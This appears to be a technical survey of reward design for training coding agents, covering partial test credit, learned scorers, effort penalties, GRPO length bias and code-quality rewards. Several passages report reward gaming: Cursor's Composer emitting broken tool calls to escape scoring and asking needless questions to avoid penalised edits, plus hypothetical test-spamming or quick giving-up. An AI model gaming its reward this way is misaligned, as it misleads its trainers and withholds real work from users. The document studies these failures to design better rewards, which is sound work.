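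This is probably because a program that passes more tests is not always closer to a solution. One problem asks programs to compute, for each number in a grid, the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and then divided, and it passed 84% of the tests before the enormous integers made it too slow. Another used a better method but had a fixable bug and passed fewer tests. Li and colleagues took 392 tasks on which every attempt had failed and asked the model DeepSeek-R1 to compare the failed programs with a correct one. On 225 of the tasks (57%), partial credit would have reinforced a program with an unpromising approach and discouraged one that needed only a small repair. DeepSeek-R1 counted any core algorithm other than the reference's as unpromising, which may be too harsh. But a direct measurement on the same tasks supports its assessment.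 One small training update on each task's failed programs barely changed the probability of a known correct solution.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, also found that rewarding the raw pass rate worked less well than pass or fail on contest problems, which they attribute to the large number of easy tests. On 53% of the problems in one collection, an untrained 8-billion-parameter model already passed more than 90% of the tests most of the time. Their method, VeRPO, lowers the weight of a test as more attempts pass it, corrects for the number of tests of similar difficulty, and adds a pass or fail reward for the full suite. They report gains of up to 8.83 points in pass@1. Li and colleagues fixed their weights before training and added no reward for full success, which may be why reweighting didn't help them.

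### CodeLift's weighting, step by step

CodeLift adapts partial credit to repositories. It puts attempts that pass exactly the same tests into one patch group, and tests that pass on exactly the same attempts into one test group. The example has three patch groups: the six attempts that changed nothing, the one that fixed three tests, and the one that fixed five and broke ten. The 100 tests fall into four groups:

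- 85 tests that pass on every attempt
- 10 tests that only the five-fix patch breaks
- 3 tests that both patches fix
- 2 tests that only the five-fix patch fixes

CodeLift then calculates the share of patch groups that fail each test group. In list order, the shares are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. An attempt's reward is the total weight of the test groups it passes. The table compares this reward with the pass rate, using GRPO's formula to calculate the advantage from each.

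| Attempt | Tests passed | Pass rate | Advantage | CodeLift reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing (six attempts) | 95 | 0.95 | +0.12 | 0.25 | −0.54 |
| Fixes three | 98 | 0.98 | +1.59 | 0.50 | +0.90 |
| Fixes five, breaks ten | 90 | 0.90 | −2.32 | 0.75 | +2.33 |

Doing nothing now earns the lowest reward, and finding every fix earns the highest. The weights also change as the policy improves. A test's weight falls to zero once every attempt passes it, and returns if a later attempt breaks the feature it checks.

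A real case from the data library pandas shows why the grouping matters. One patch added a deprecation warning, which three tests checked, but failed two other requirements, each checked by one test. Another patch met those two requirements but failed the warning tests. The first patch had the higher pass rate, 0.78 to 0.67, but the second had the higher CodeLift score, 0.63 to 0.38.

Grouping tests can also make the reward understate how much an attempt broke. In the worked example, CodeLift counts ten broken tests as one fault because they failed together. That is reasonable if all ten check one function, but with only eight attempts to compare, tests of unrelated features can easily fail together.

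In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model for 200 steps with each reward:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | SWE-bench Verified, pass@8 | SWE-bench Pro (Python), pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.0% | 50.6% | 12.2% |
| Pass or fail | 34.6% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| VeRPO, adapted to repositories | 34.5% | 55.4% | 19.5% |
| CodeLift | 38.3% | 62.8% | 20.2% |

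The 95% interval for CodeLift's lead over pass or fail at pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified is 2.1 to 5.3 points. The interval covers only variation between issues, not between training runs, because each reward had a single run. A second model, trained on different tasks, also did better with CodeLift, whether or not the advantage formula divided by the standard deviation. The weighting alone accounts for only 1.2 points of the lead on SWE-bench Verified, but 3.3 points on SWE-bench Pro. The rest comes from CodeLift's credit for intermediate steps.

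### A learned score

Partial credit still requires tests that run. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge attempts without running anything. It reads the full record of an attempt and the final patch, then answers YES or NO to whether the agent resolved the issue. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. They trained it on about 100,000 attempts that they had labelled by running tests, so faults in those tests may have carried over into its judgement.

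Developers already use such scorers to pick the best of several attempts. Two early versions did this almost equally well, raising the share of solved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 points. But when used as rewards, one supported steady improvement and the other made training collapse. Picking the best attempt only requires that a correct one score highest, whereas training uses the score of every attempt.

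Shum and colleagues therefore measured two more properties, accuracy and calibration. For accuracy they used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The version that supported steady training had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other's. Calibration is how closely scores match success rates. When scores are well calibrated, about 70% of attempts with a score of 0.7 succeed. The same version had about a third of the other's calibration error.

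The mathematical argument for calibration uses the raw score as the reward. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score, so overrating every attempt at an issue by the same amount does no harm. Errors that differ between attempts are harmful, for instance if the scorer overrates long, confident transcripts. The experiment can't show how much calibration matters by itself, because the scorer that failed was worse on both measures.

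The finished SWE-RM had an AUC of 0.783 on attempts by one Qwen coding agent, so it still ranked a failed attempt above a successful one in about one pair in five. It worked best as a reward when combined with tests. The combined reward added 1 to SWE-RM's score if the tests passed, added nothing if they failed, and subtracted 0.5 if the agent never finished. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when trained with tests alone, a difference of 15 issues with one attempt at each.

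Training on the learned score without the tests produced faster early progress but weaker results later. On four other benchmarks, it roughly matched training on tests, scoring 33.0% against 33.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, for example. Training with a poorly calibrated scorer reached only 21.0% on that benchmark.

Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, the combined reward also ranks passing programs. Even when all eight attempts pass, the policy moves toward those the scorer rates higher, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would turn a difference between 1.97 and 1.99 into a full-sized advantage. If the scorer gives higher scores to conventional-looking patches, the policy will drift toward them on issues it can already solve.

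### Similarity to the human patch

Wei and colleagues compared patches with the maintainers' own using Python's `SequenceMatcher`, which divides twice the number of matching characters by the total number of characters in both texts. An answer in the wrong format scored −1.

Suppose the maintainers fixed the configuration reader with the line `if not text: return {}`. The line `if text: return {}` would throw away every non-empty file, yet it scores 0.90. The line `if len(text) == 0: return dict()` does exactly what the maintainers' line does and scores 0.63.

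So the reward favours the maintainers' naming, layout and idioms, sometimes at the expense of correctness. Reviewers may welcome code that follows a project's conventions. But each issue has only one target text, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge may keep the model from exploring equivalent solutions. This reward is more directly connected to formulaic code than any other in this section.

Partial credit worked better here. Wei and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for reproducing the patch exactly and 0 otherwise, and its average reward stayed near zero because real patches vary too much to match. Training with the graded reward raised the share of issues repaired from 5.4% to 34.8% when the model was given the relevant files. Much of that gain came from learning the answer format, which the original model got right only 12.2% of the time. A model that had learned the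 format from worked examples repaired 29.6% of issues.

Other projects found text similarity a weaker reward than a learned judgement. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), rewarding text similarity reduced syntax errors without improving reasoning, while a learned score improved performance but increased syntax errors. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports better repairs when a language model judged whether two patches had the same meaning. It also reports that text similarity scores below 0.5 were unreliable.

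### Rewards for intermediate steps

CodeLift also lets credit vary between the steps of an attempt. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, the training program saves the state of the repository and later scores it with the hidden tests. It then compares that score with the average final score of the other attempts.

In one NumPy issue, the agent's first repair passed all eight tests, but it then rewrote the repair and failed five. A reward based only on the final patch would give the whole attempt an advantage of −0.52, whereas CodeLift gives the first repair +0.14 and only the rewrite −0.52.

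The method also penalises unfinished work. In an issue from the web library aiohttp, the agent added a necessary version check but forgot an import, which broke other tests. It then added the import, and all the tests passed. CodeLift gives the first stretch of work −0.86, even though it includes the version check, which is part of the correct patch.

An agent could avoid this penalty by not running tests until it has finished editing. Xu and colleagues recorded 1,047 intermediate stretches of work in the run with step-level credit and 5,741 in the run without it. They also found fewer regressions, which could explain the drop, but so could later testing. At 64 issues and eight attempts per round, 1,047 stretches is about one for every hundred attempts. A gain of 2.5 points on SWE-bench Verified is surprising for a change that affected so few attempts, and part of it may be luck, since each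 method was run only once.

CodeLift's intermediate scores at least depend on what the code does. Rewarding an action because it usually accompanies progress is riskier, because the agent can learn to perform the action without making progress. If each test run earns a reward of 0.1, the agent can run the same test ten times. If the reward is for writing a script that reproduces the bug, an empty script may be enough. A learned scorer that reads the transcript might similarly reward confident claims that the bug is gone.

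One safeguard is potential-based reward, which rewards the change in score between steps. If the code goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.7, the steps earn +0.3 and −0.1. The total always equals the last score minus the first, so an agent gains nothing by repeatedly breaking and repairing a feature. *Satori-SWE* reports that such rewards taught a model to keep improving its patches over several rounds. CodeLift instead rewards the level reached. In the paper's example, an attempt scores 0.5, 0.8 and then 0.7 while the others average 0.25, so the last stretch gets +0.45 (0.7 − 0.25) even though it made the code worse.

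Another safeguard is to reward good steps only when the result is right. Masud and colleagues describe one such method, Posterior-GRPO, which rewards the quality of a model's reasoning only if the program passes its tests.

### Which conditions favour which reward

Pass or fail is the sensible default when the tests are sound and the policy solves a fair share of its tasks. A developer can check the second condition before training, with little compute, by sampling eight attempts at each task and counting the tasks that have both passes and failures. If all eight attempts fail on nearly every task, switching to easier tasks may be enough.

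Weighted partial credit makes sense when hard tasks are unavoidable and several requirements can fail separately. If only one test fails before the fix, the raw pass rate can show whether an attempt broke something else, but not how close it came to passing that test. Every published comparison here is evidence against using the raw pass rate, especially in repositories with many old tests.

A learned score works best when added to test results. It can also replace them when running the code takes too much time or computing power, provided the developer checks its accuracy and calibration on attempts by the model being trained. Masud and colleagues warn that learned evaluators can drift as models change, so this check needs repeating. They recommend similarity rewards mainly for tasks such as code completion, where the output is often a fragment that cannot run. For whole patches, similarity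 rewards are a fallback when a project's tests won't run, and they also suit developers who want code that looks like the maintainers'.

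## Charging for length and effort

An agent that fixes the configuration reader in 12 steps and one that takes 120 both earn a reward of 1. The second uses far more of its user's time and money, but a pass-or-fail reward depends only on the result. If reading three more files raises the chance of passing from 0.800 to 0.801, the average reward rises by 0.001, however long the reading takes. Eight attempts at one issue could hardly reveal such a small difference, but over many thousands of attempts, training will favour a general habit of reading and checking more if the habit helps at all.

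### SWE-2's price on effort

Cognition put a price on effort when it trained SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward as

$$R = S - \lambda_e C,$$

where $S$ is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the attempt's cost, and $\lambda_e$ is the price of one unit of cost at effort level $e$. The effort level is a setting that determines how much work the model puts into a task.

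Suppose an agent passes 80% of the time using 10 units of effort, and extra checking would raise the pass rate to 84% but use 13 units. The checking adds 0.04 to the average success and 3λ to the average charge, so it raises the average reward only if λ is below 0.04/3, or about 0.013. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.71 at λ = 0.01, but falls from 0.60 to 0.58 at λ = 0.02.

Cognition chose λ, the penalty per unit of cost, using the base model's Pareto frontier, the curve that shows the best success rate available at each cost. It set λ for each effort level to the slope of the curve at that point. A higher λ would let the model raise its reward by doing less, so max effort would drift toward medium, while a lower one would make medium drift toward max. When λ equals the slope, a small move along the curve gains nothing, so the model can improve its reward only by solving more tasks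 at the same cost or the same tasks at a lower cost. Extra effort usually adds less and less to the success rate, so max effort should have the lowest λ.

A cost term also changes which groups of attempts provide a training signal. When all eight attempts pass, a pass or fail reward provides no signal, whereas SWE-2's reward favours the lower-cost attempts. It also favours lower-cost attempts when all eight fail. At λ = 0.01, a failure with a cost of 10 units scores −0.10 and one with a cost of 60 scores −0.60, so training encourages the agent to give up early. On hard tasks, many groups contain no success, and the agent can learn only from differences in cost within those groups.

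GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse. If seven passing attempts use 10 units and one uses 9, the one that uses 9 gets an advantage of +2.65 whether λ is 0.01 or 0.0001, because the division cancels λ. A designer who wants λ to control the strength of the penalty should leave the division out.

### How SWE-2 behaves

Users had complained that Cognition's SWE-1.7 explored too much and overthought simple tasks. Cognition compared it with its successor, SWE-2, on the 100 tasks of FrontierCode 1.1 Main, Cognition's own benchmark, with three runs per task. SWE-1.7 averaged 127 steps per run, while SWE-2 averaged 53 at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at max. At medium effort, SWE-2 also started editing earlier than SWE-1.7, at a median of step 18 rather than step 48, and scored higher at 81% lower cost.

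These are the developer's own figures, and the effort penalty can't fully explain them. SWE-2 started from Kimi K3, which has almost three times as many parameters as SWE-1.7's base model. Cognition also tripled the number of training environments, added tasks that test instruction-following and made its verifiers stricter. It attributes the largest efficiency gains to better judgement about which parts of a codebase matter, which could come from the stronger base model as easily as from the effort penalty.

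The three effort levels make a cleaner comparison because they share the same weights and training data. At high and max effort, SWE-2 plans more, explores more of the code and does more complex verification. But K3 already had effort levels, so SWE-2 may have inherited some of these differences. A direct test would be to train K3 twice, once with λ set to zero, and compare how many steps the two resulting models take.

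### Penalties that made training collapse

Two other projects had trouble with penalties on length or time. In the *Arctic-SWE* experiments, Liu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model with and without a penalty on the number of turns and the amount of text the model had to read. The penalised run reached an early peak of 60.0% on SWE-bench Verified at update 250, then fell to 20.3% by update 350. A run that also penalised the model's own output fell to 8.4% by update 500. Averaged over ten checkpoints, the scores were 51.9% without a penalty, 45.4% with the penalty on turns and reading, and 42.6% when output was penalised too. Each version was run only once, but the paper puts the ordinary spread between runs at about 2 points, far less than the gap between either penalised run and the unpenalised one. The final recipe has no length penalty.

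Cognition reported in a post on X that training SWE-check, its fast model for finding bugs, for capability and speed together from the start made the model collapse into quick but shallow behaviour. Cognition therefore trained it for capability first, then added a penalty for delay, calibrated on how long people in the company waited for the tool before switching away.

The reward for quick failure may explain both collapses, since a model that still fails most of its tasks can often reduce its cost more easily than it can find a correct fix. SWE-2's training included the cost term in a single run, but K3 had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on coding. All three cases therefore fit the advice to penalize effort only once a model can do the work. However, none of them isolates the effect of timing, and the penalties and models differed widely.

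### Kimi K3's token budgets

According to Cognition, Kimi K3's developer trained a separate expert model for each combination of domain and effort level, then trained one model to imitate them all. *Kimi K3*, a third-party inventory of the release, lists nine experts. The combined model launched with max effort as the default, and low and high levels were to follow (Kimi, 2026). During training, K3's token budget depended on the problem and on how far training had progressed.

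The simplest token budget gives a reward of 1 to an attempt that passes within a limit, say 50,000 tokens, and 0 to any other attempt. A passing attempt that uses 49,000 tokens then earns the same reward as one that uses 10,000, but going slightly over the limit loses the whole reward. A per-token penalty instead reduces the reward by the same amount for every token. It also lets the policy use more tokens on problems where more work helps, whereas setting a budget for each problem requires estimating how much work that problem needs. An advantage of this simple budget is that it doesn't reward quick failure, because every failed attempt earns 0 regardless of length.

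Cognition presents its method as more principled, and a single run is simpler than nine experts. But its results don't show that the method works better, because SWE-2 started with everything K3 had learned under budgets.

### A length bias in the loss formula

A designer who never mentions length may still reward it. GRPO, in its original form, averages the update over the tokens of each attempt before averaging over attempts. Leaving out the clipping, it maximises

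$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\rho_{i,t}A_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for its token $t$. The weight on each token is therefore proportional to $A_i/L_i$. If two failed attempts both have an advantage of −1, each token in a 2,000-token failure gets a weight of −0.0005 and each token in a 10,000-token failure only −0.0001. Among passing attempts, the short one gets the stronger push per token.

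Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's division by response length makes correct answers shorter and incorrect ones longer. They suggest that the formula may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, which many readers took as a sign of developing reasoning. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. In their experiments on mathematics problems, it stopped incorrect responses from growing longer and longer while preserving performance. They also found the division by length in several popular open-source programs for PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

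Later evidence fits this account. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that, with GRPO's averaging, incorrect responses tended to be much longer than correct ones. That alone doesn't establish the cause, because hard problems produce both long answers and wrong ones. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers can treat it as a warning sign when responses keep getting longer while accuracy stays flat.

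The bias could matter more for agents, whose attempts vary widely in length. Liu and colleagues at Snowflake point out that averaging within each attempt gives a 5-turn attempt and a 100-turn attempt equal weight. If turns are of similar length, each token in the long attempt counts a twentieth as much, so an agent that fails after 100 turns is penalised very little for each step. Switching to an average over all tokens in the batch raised their model's mean score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.2% to 52.6%. They attribute the gain to useful behaviour in long attempts, and the result is about accuracy rather than length.

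Giving every token equal weight also lets long attempts dominate the update. Suppose two attempts pass with 20,000 tokens each and six fail with 60,000 each. The ordinary baseline is the average reward, 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Multiplied by the number of tokens, the total upward push is 30,000 and the total downward push is 90,000. A length-weighted baseline counts each reward in proportion to the attempt's length, which gives 40,000/400,000, or 0.10. The advantages become +0.90 and −0.10, and the two pushes balance at 36,000 each.

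In theory, changing a baseline makes updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Cognition says that a length-weighted baseline significantly stabilised its training. Cognition has used one since SWE-1.6, so the baseline can't explain why SWE-2 takes fewer steps than SWE-1.7. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) attributes training collapses on long tasks to noisy updates, and criticises ordinary group baselines for ignoring differences between attempts. Its baseline uses an estimate of how strongly each token affects the update.

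### Ending an attempt at the first malformed turn

Agents also make formatting mistakes. To run a command, the model must write it in a fixed format that a program called a parser can turn into an action. If the format is wrong, the surrounding software often returns a hint and lets the agent continue. That helps in everyday use, but in training, if the agent recovers and the attempt passes, the reward reinforces the malformed turn along with the rest of the attempt.

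Liu and colleagues studied the effect by repeatedly training their 4-billion-parameter model on 160 tasks that it could already solve at least once in four attempts. With a sound method, the model should eventually learn to solve nearly all of them and keep solving them. With a public recipe that allowed malformed turns, its success rate climbed to about 70% but collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. The team then required an explicit submission and ended any attempt, with a reward of 0, at its first invalid format, repeated command or exhausted limit. Success rose to a plateau of 74.5% but began to collapse from the 42nd pass, again with format problems.

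The rule missed some errors because it checked each command after the parser had read it, and parsers silently repair many errors. Liu and colleagues wrote 13 malformed turns to measure this. Three public training frameworks executed a command for 8 to 10 of them, and a fourth did so for 7 of the 10 that applied to it. A duplicated parameter turned one valid, harmless command to list files into a command to delete a folder, because the parsers kept only the last value. The team's own rule let 6 of the 13 through.

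Checking the raw tokens before parsing caught all 13. With this check, training no longer collapsed, and success held at around 80%. Success reached 95.8% after the team also fixed several faults in how the software generated attempts and updated the model. With those fixes but without the raw-token check, training still collapsed. The exact success rates are less reliable than the overall pattern, because one rerun with the check stayed below 60%.

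By design, the rule creates false rejects, because an agent on its way to a correct fix gets 0 for one formatting error. But a reward of 0 can't discourage malformed turns when every other attempt also scores 0. In their later runs, Liu and colleagues lowered the reward for malformed attempts to −1. If seven attempts fail normally and one is malformed, the average reward is −0.125, so the malformed attempt has an advantage of −0.875 and each of the others has an advantage of +0.125.

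### Avoiding the penalty instead of the mistake

Cursor at first handled invalid commands differently, and the result shows why these commands need a score. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. Cursor serves a version to users, turns their responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions before release. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the codebase and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

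Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Discarded examples are never directly reinforced, but training keeps lowering the probability of other kinds of failure. Because probabilities must add up to one, broken calls can become more common if training doesn't lower their probability too. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick, whereas AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) calls it the path of least resistance, which is closer to the mechanism. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

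Together AI dropped attempts that hit a limit, which stopped training from reinforcing random edits. In principle this creates the same loophole, since an agent could avoid being scored on a hopeless task by continuing until it hits a limit. Giving every such attempt a reward of 0 would solve both problems but would also penalise some correct patches.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Suppose a kept edit earns +1 and a rejected one −1. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept is worth −0.2 on average, while a question is worth 0. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but under Cursor's reward the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Avoiding penalties raises the reward, so a rising reward can hide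 this problem. Cursor noticed it by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and then changed the reward to stabilise that rate.

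## Rewarding code quality that tests do not see

Whether users keep an agent's edit depends on both what the code does and how it reads, but tests check only what it does. A patch can pass every test and still duplicate logic from elsewhere in the project, catch errors needlessly, explain the obvious in comments, make a function too long to follow easily, or break the conventions of the surrounding code.

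Suppose each line of a configuration file holds one setting, and the project already has a helper, `parse_line`, that splits a line at its first equals sign and strips the spaces. An agent might write the reader in three lines:

```python
def read_config(path):
    with open(path) as file:
        return dict(parse_line(line) for line in file if line.strip())
```

It might also write this:

```python
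def read_config(path):
    # Initialise the settings dictionary
    settings = {}
    try:
        # Open the file and read all the lines
        with open(path) as file:
            lines = file.readlines()
        # Return an empty dictionary if the file is empty
        if len(lines) == 0:
            return {}
        # Process each line
        for line in lines:
            if line.strip() != "":
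                key, value = line.split("=", 1)
                settings[key.strip()] = value.strip()
    except Exception as error:
        raise error
    return settings
```

Both versions return the same results and raise the same errors, so both earn a reward of 1. The longer one repeats the helper's logic, catches exceptions only to raise them again, and checks for an empty file, which the loop would handle anyway. If the project later allows colons as separators, someone will have to remember to change the rule in two places.

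### Code that agents extend themselves

Habits like these do little harm in one patch but more as a program grows. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how this harm grows, using 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote for the previous one, but not the earlier conversation. One problem asks for a code-search tool that at first handles only Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that designs its first version only for Python has to rewrite that code or work around it later. The agent never sees the tests or the quality scores.

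The benchmark has two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 rules for wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complex. It builds on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by one with each branch. Every function $f$ gets a mass,

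$$\mathrm{mass}(f) = \mathrm{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\mathrm{lines}(f)},$$

and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose one function has a complexity of 12 and 49 lines, for a mass of 12 × 7 = 84, and all the others are simple and have a combined mass of 116. Erosion is then 84/200, or 0.42.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the model gave each of seven command-line options its own pair of nearly identical branches. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints.

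Orlanski and colleagues also scored 473 open-source Python repositories. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose on average (0.44 against 0.19) and twice as eroded (0.68 against 0.34). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents' programs were new while most of the repositories were mature, and because the rules target waste that people had noticed in agents' code. But the rise in verbosity over a run hardly depends on the rules, since duplication grew by 96% and rule violations per line grew by only 0.3%. Erosion also tended to rise in the repositories, but less consistently (in 53% of them).

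### What maintainers reject

These measures matter only if the people who maintain software object to the same things. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI models, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) They judged each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. As a baseline, they also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

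METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rate by 0.68. After this correction, the rate was still 24 percentage points below their test pass rate, compared with 35 points before it, and about half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

Style explains only part of that gap. Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to fix the issue, broke other code or was badly written, and The Decoder stresses in its account of the study that many rejections were for functional errors. Better tests could catch those errors. Only the rejections for quality call for a different kind of reward, and their number varied by developer. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in quality. The agents also had a single attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, so the study doesn't show that they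 were incapable of writing acceptable code.

Cognition's FrontierCode turns a maintainer's judgement into a score. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. Each task has a list of weighted criteria, some of which are blockers that a patch must meet for the maintainer to accept it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the total weight of the criteria it meets.

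Besides ordinary tests, the criteria include a scope check that limits which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may add. The agent's own tests must fail on the original, faulty code, because a test that passes there does not detect the fault. A language model grades readability and design. Since a good solution may use different function names from the maintainer's, another model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose.

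In one task, agents had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error. The output was correct, but if someone later redirects `LOG_WARNING` to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made this flaw a reason to block the change.

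When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on its 100-task main set. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 53.3% on version 1.1, according to Cognition. These scores combine correctness with quality, and quality may account for only a small share. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a single-author review of 628 studies that also reports new experiments, puts the quality penalty on FrontierCode at 1.25 to 7.59 points for current frontier models.

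### Does training on tests cause it?

All three studies examine finished models, so their results don't show which stage of training produced the faults. Pretraining is one possible cause, since that is when a model first learns to write code. But the average repository in *SlopCodeBench* is far less verbose than an agent's program, so pretraining could have caused the faults only through some other part of the data, such as tutorials with a comment on every line.

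Training on human preferences could also lead coding agents to write long programs. Kadam cites work by Singhal and colleagues, who found that such training increased reward largely by making responses longer.

Prompts also affect code quality. The standard prompt in *SlopCodeBench* asks the agent only to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies. When Orlanski and colleagues added a list of wasteful patterns to avoid, GPT-5.5's verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21 and its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, which is below the average for human repositories. The share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most models, quality started higher but still declined from one checkpoint to the next. But on short tasks, Kadam found that asking for high quality in a single prompt increased the number of warnings from code analysers on every model. Much of the slop is therefore a default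 that the right instructions can change, although training may well have set that default.

A direct experiment would score one model's style before and after reinforcement learning that rewards only passing tests. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) comes closest. Yao, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes, using the share of tests passed as the reward, and checked two properties that the tests did not measure. On contest problems they ran MyPy, a tool that reports missing or inconsistent type annotations in Python. On database tasks they looked for SQL injection, a weakness that lets an attacker's input become part of a database command.

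| Model size | No MyPy warnings: before | After | No injection risk: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.8% | 17.3% | 54.1% | 4.7% |
| 3 billion | 14.1% | 14.6% | 45.9% | 8.2% |
| 7 billion | 15.8% | 15.0% | 88.2% | 5.9% |

Type annotations barely changed in the two larger models, with a difference of only 4 programs out of 519 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Security got much worse at every model size, even though the share of database tasks with working code rose. The models started with very different rates of unsafe queries, but all ended above 90%. A safe query passes the same tests as an unsafe one, so the reward alone can't explain the shift. Perhaps pasting the user's input straight into the query is the easiest way to get complicated conditions right. Unsafe programs would then pass more often, and training would reinforce them more. Yao and colleagues don't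 test this, and their detector deliberately flags doubtful cases. There are only 85 database tasks, but a fall from 75 safe programs to 5 is too large to be chance.

For agents, the evidence is less direct. Orlanski and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2, which Cursor trained from Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 passed every test of the new features at 16.3% of checkpoints, compared with 9.7% for Kimi K2.5. Erosion was 0.72 for both models, and verbosity was 0.44 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.45 for Composer 2. These results are consistent with the training having left style unchanged, but each model ran in its own developer's software, and Cursor rewarded more than passing tests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists "behavioral reward development" among its methods.

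*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, but it concerns the agent's own verification rather than its style. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone raised pass@1 on held-out issues from 35.2% to 39.6%, while a score called verification precision rose only from 26.8 to 28.5. When the reward also covered verification, that score reached 38.4.

SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode's main set, compared with 44.2% for Kimi K3, its starting point. Both scores combine quality with correctness, so the gain is only weak evidence about style.

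Newer models do not write steadily worse code. Kadam found that, across thirteen current models, the ones that solved more contest problems wrote code with fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines (correlation −0.96). In *SlopCodeBench*, erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49 between GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.5, but rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.76, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. If test-based training made code steadily messier, the strongest models would probably not have the fewest warnings, unless something else in their training more than made up for it.

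None of these comparisons measures duplication, needless comments or oversized functions before and after training on tests alone, and Kadam describes the effect of reinforcement learning on code verbosity as unstudied. So there is no direct evidence that a test-based reward makes code verbose, though there is good evidence from small models that it can change a property the tests ignore, sometimes drastically.

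### Linters and complexity measures

The cheapest way to put quality into the reward is a linter, a program that inspects code without running it and reports poor style or likely mistakes. Yao and colleagues used their two checkers in this way, with the reward

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha) f,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the checker finds nothing and 0 otherwise, $f$ is the share of tests passed, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Code that doesn't run gets −1. For the 7-billion-parameter model on contest problems, the results were:

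| Reward | Passes all tests | No MyPy warnings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Tests and MyPy | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Adding the checker did not reduce correctness. Just asking for maintainable code had brought the share of programs without warnings to 23.1%. Fine-tuning on clean examples brought it to 86.9%, but only 52.6% of those programs passed the tests.

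However, MyPy produced both the reward and the score, and a program without warnings isn't necessarily better. An agent can meet a requirement for annotations by using the type `Any`, which permits every value and gives the reader no information. Even informative annotations are a stylistic choice, and the agent may add them to projects whose maintainers don't use them.

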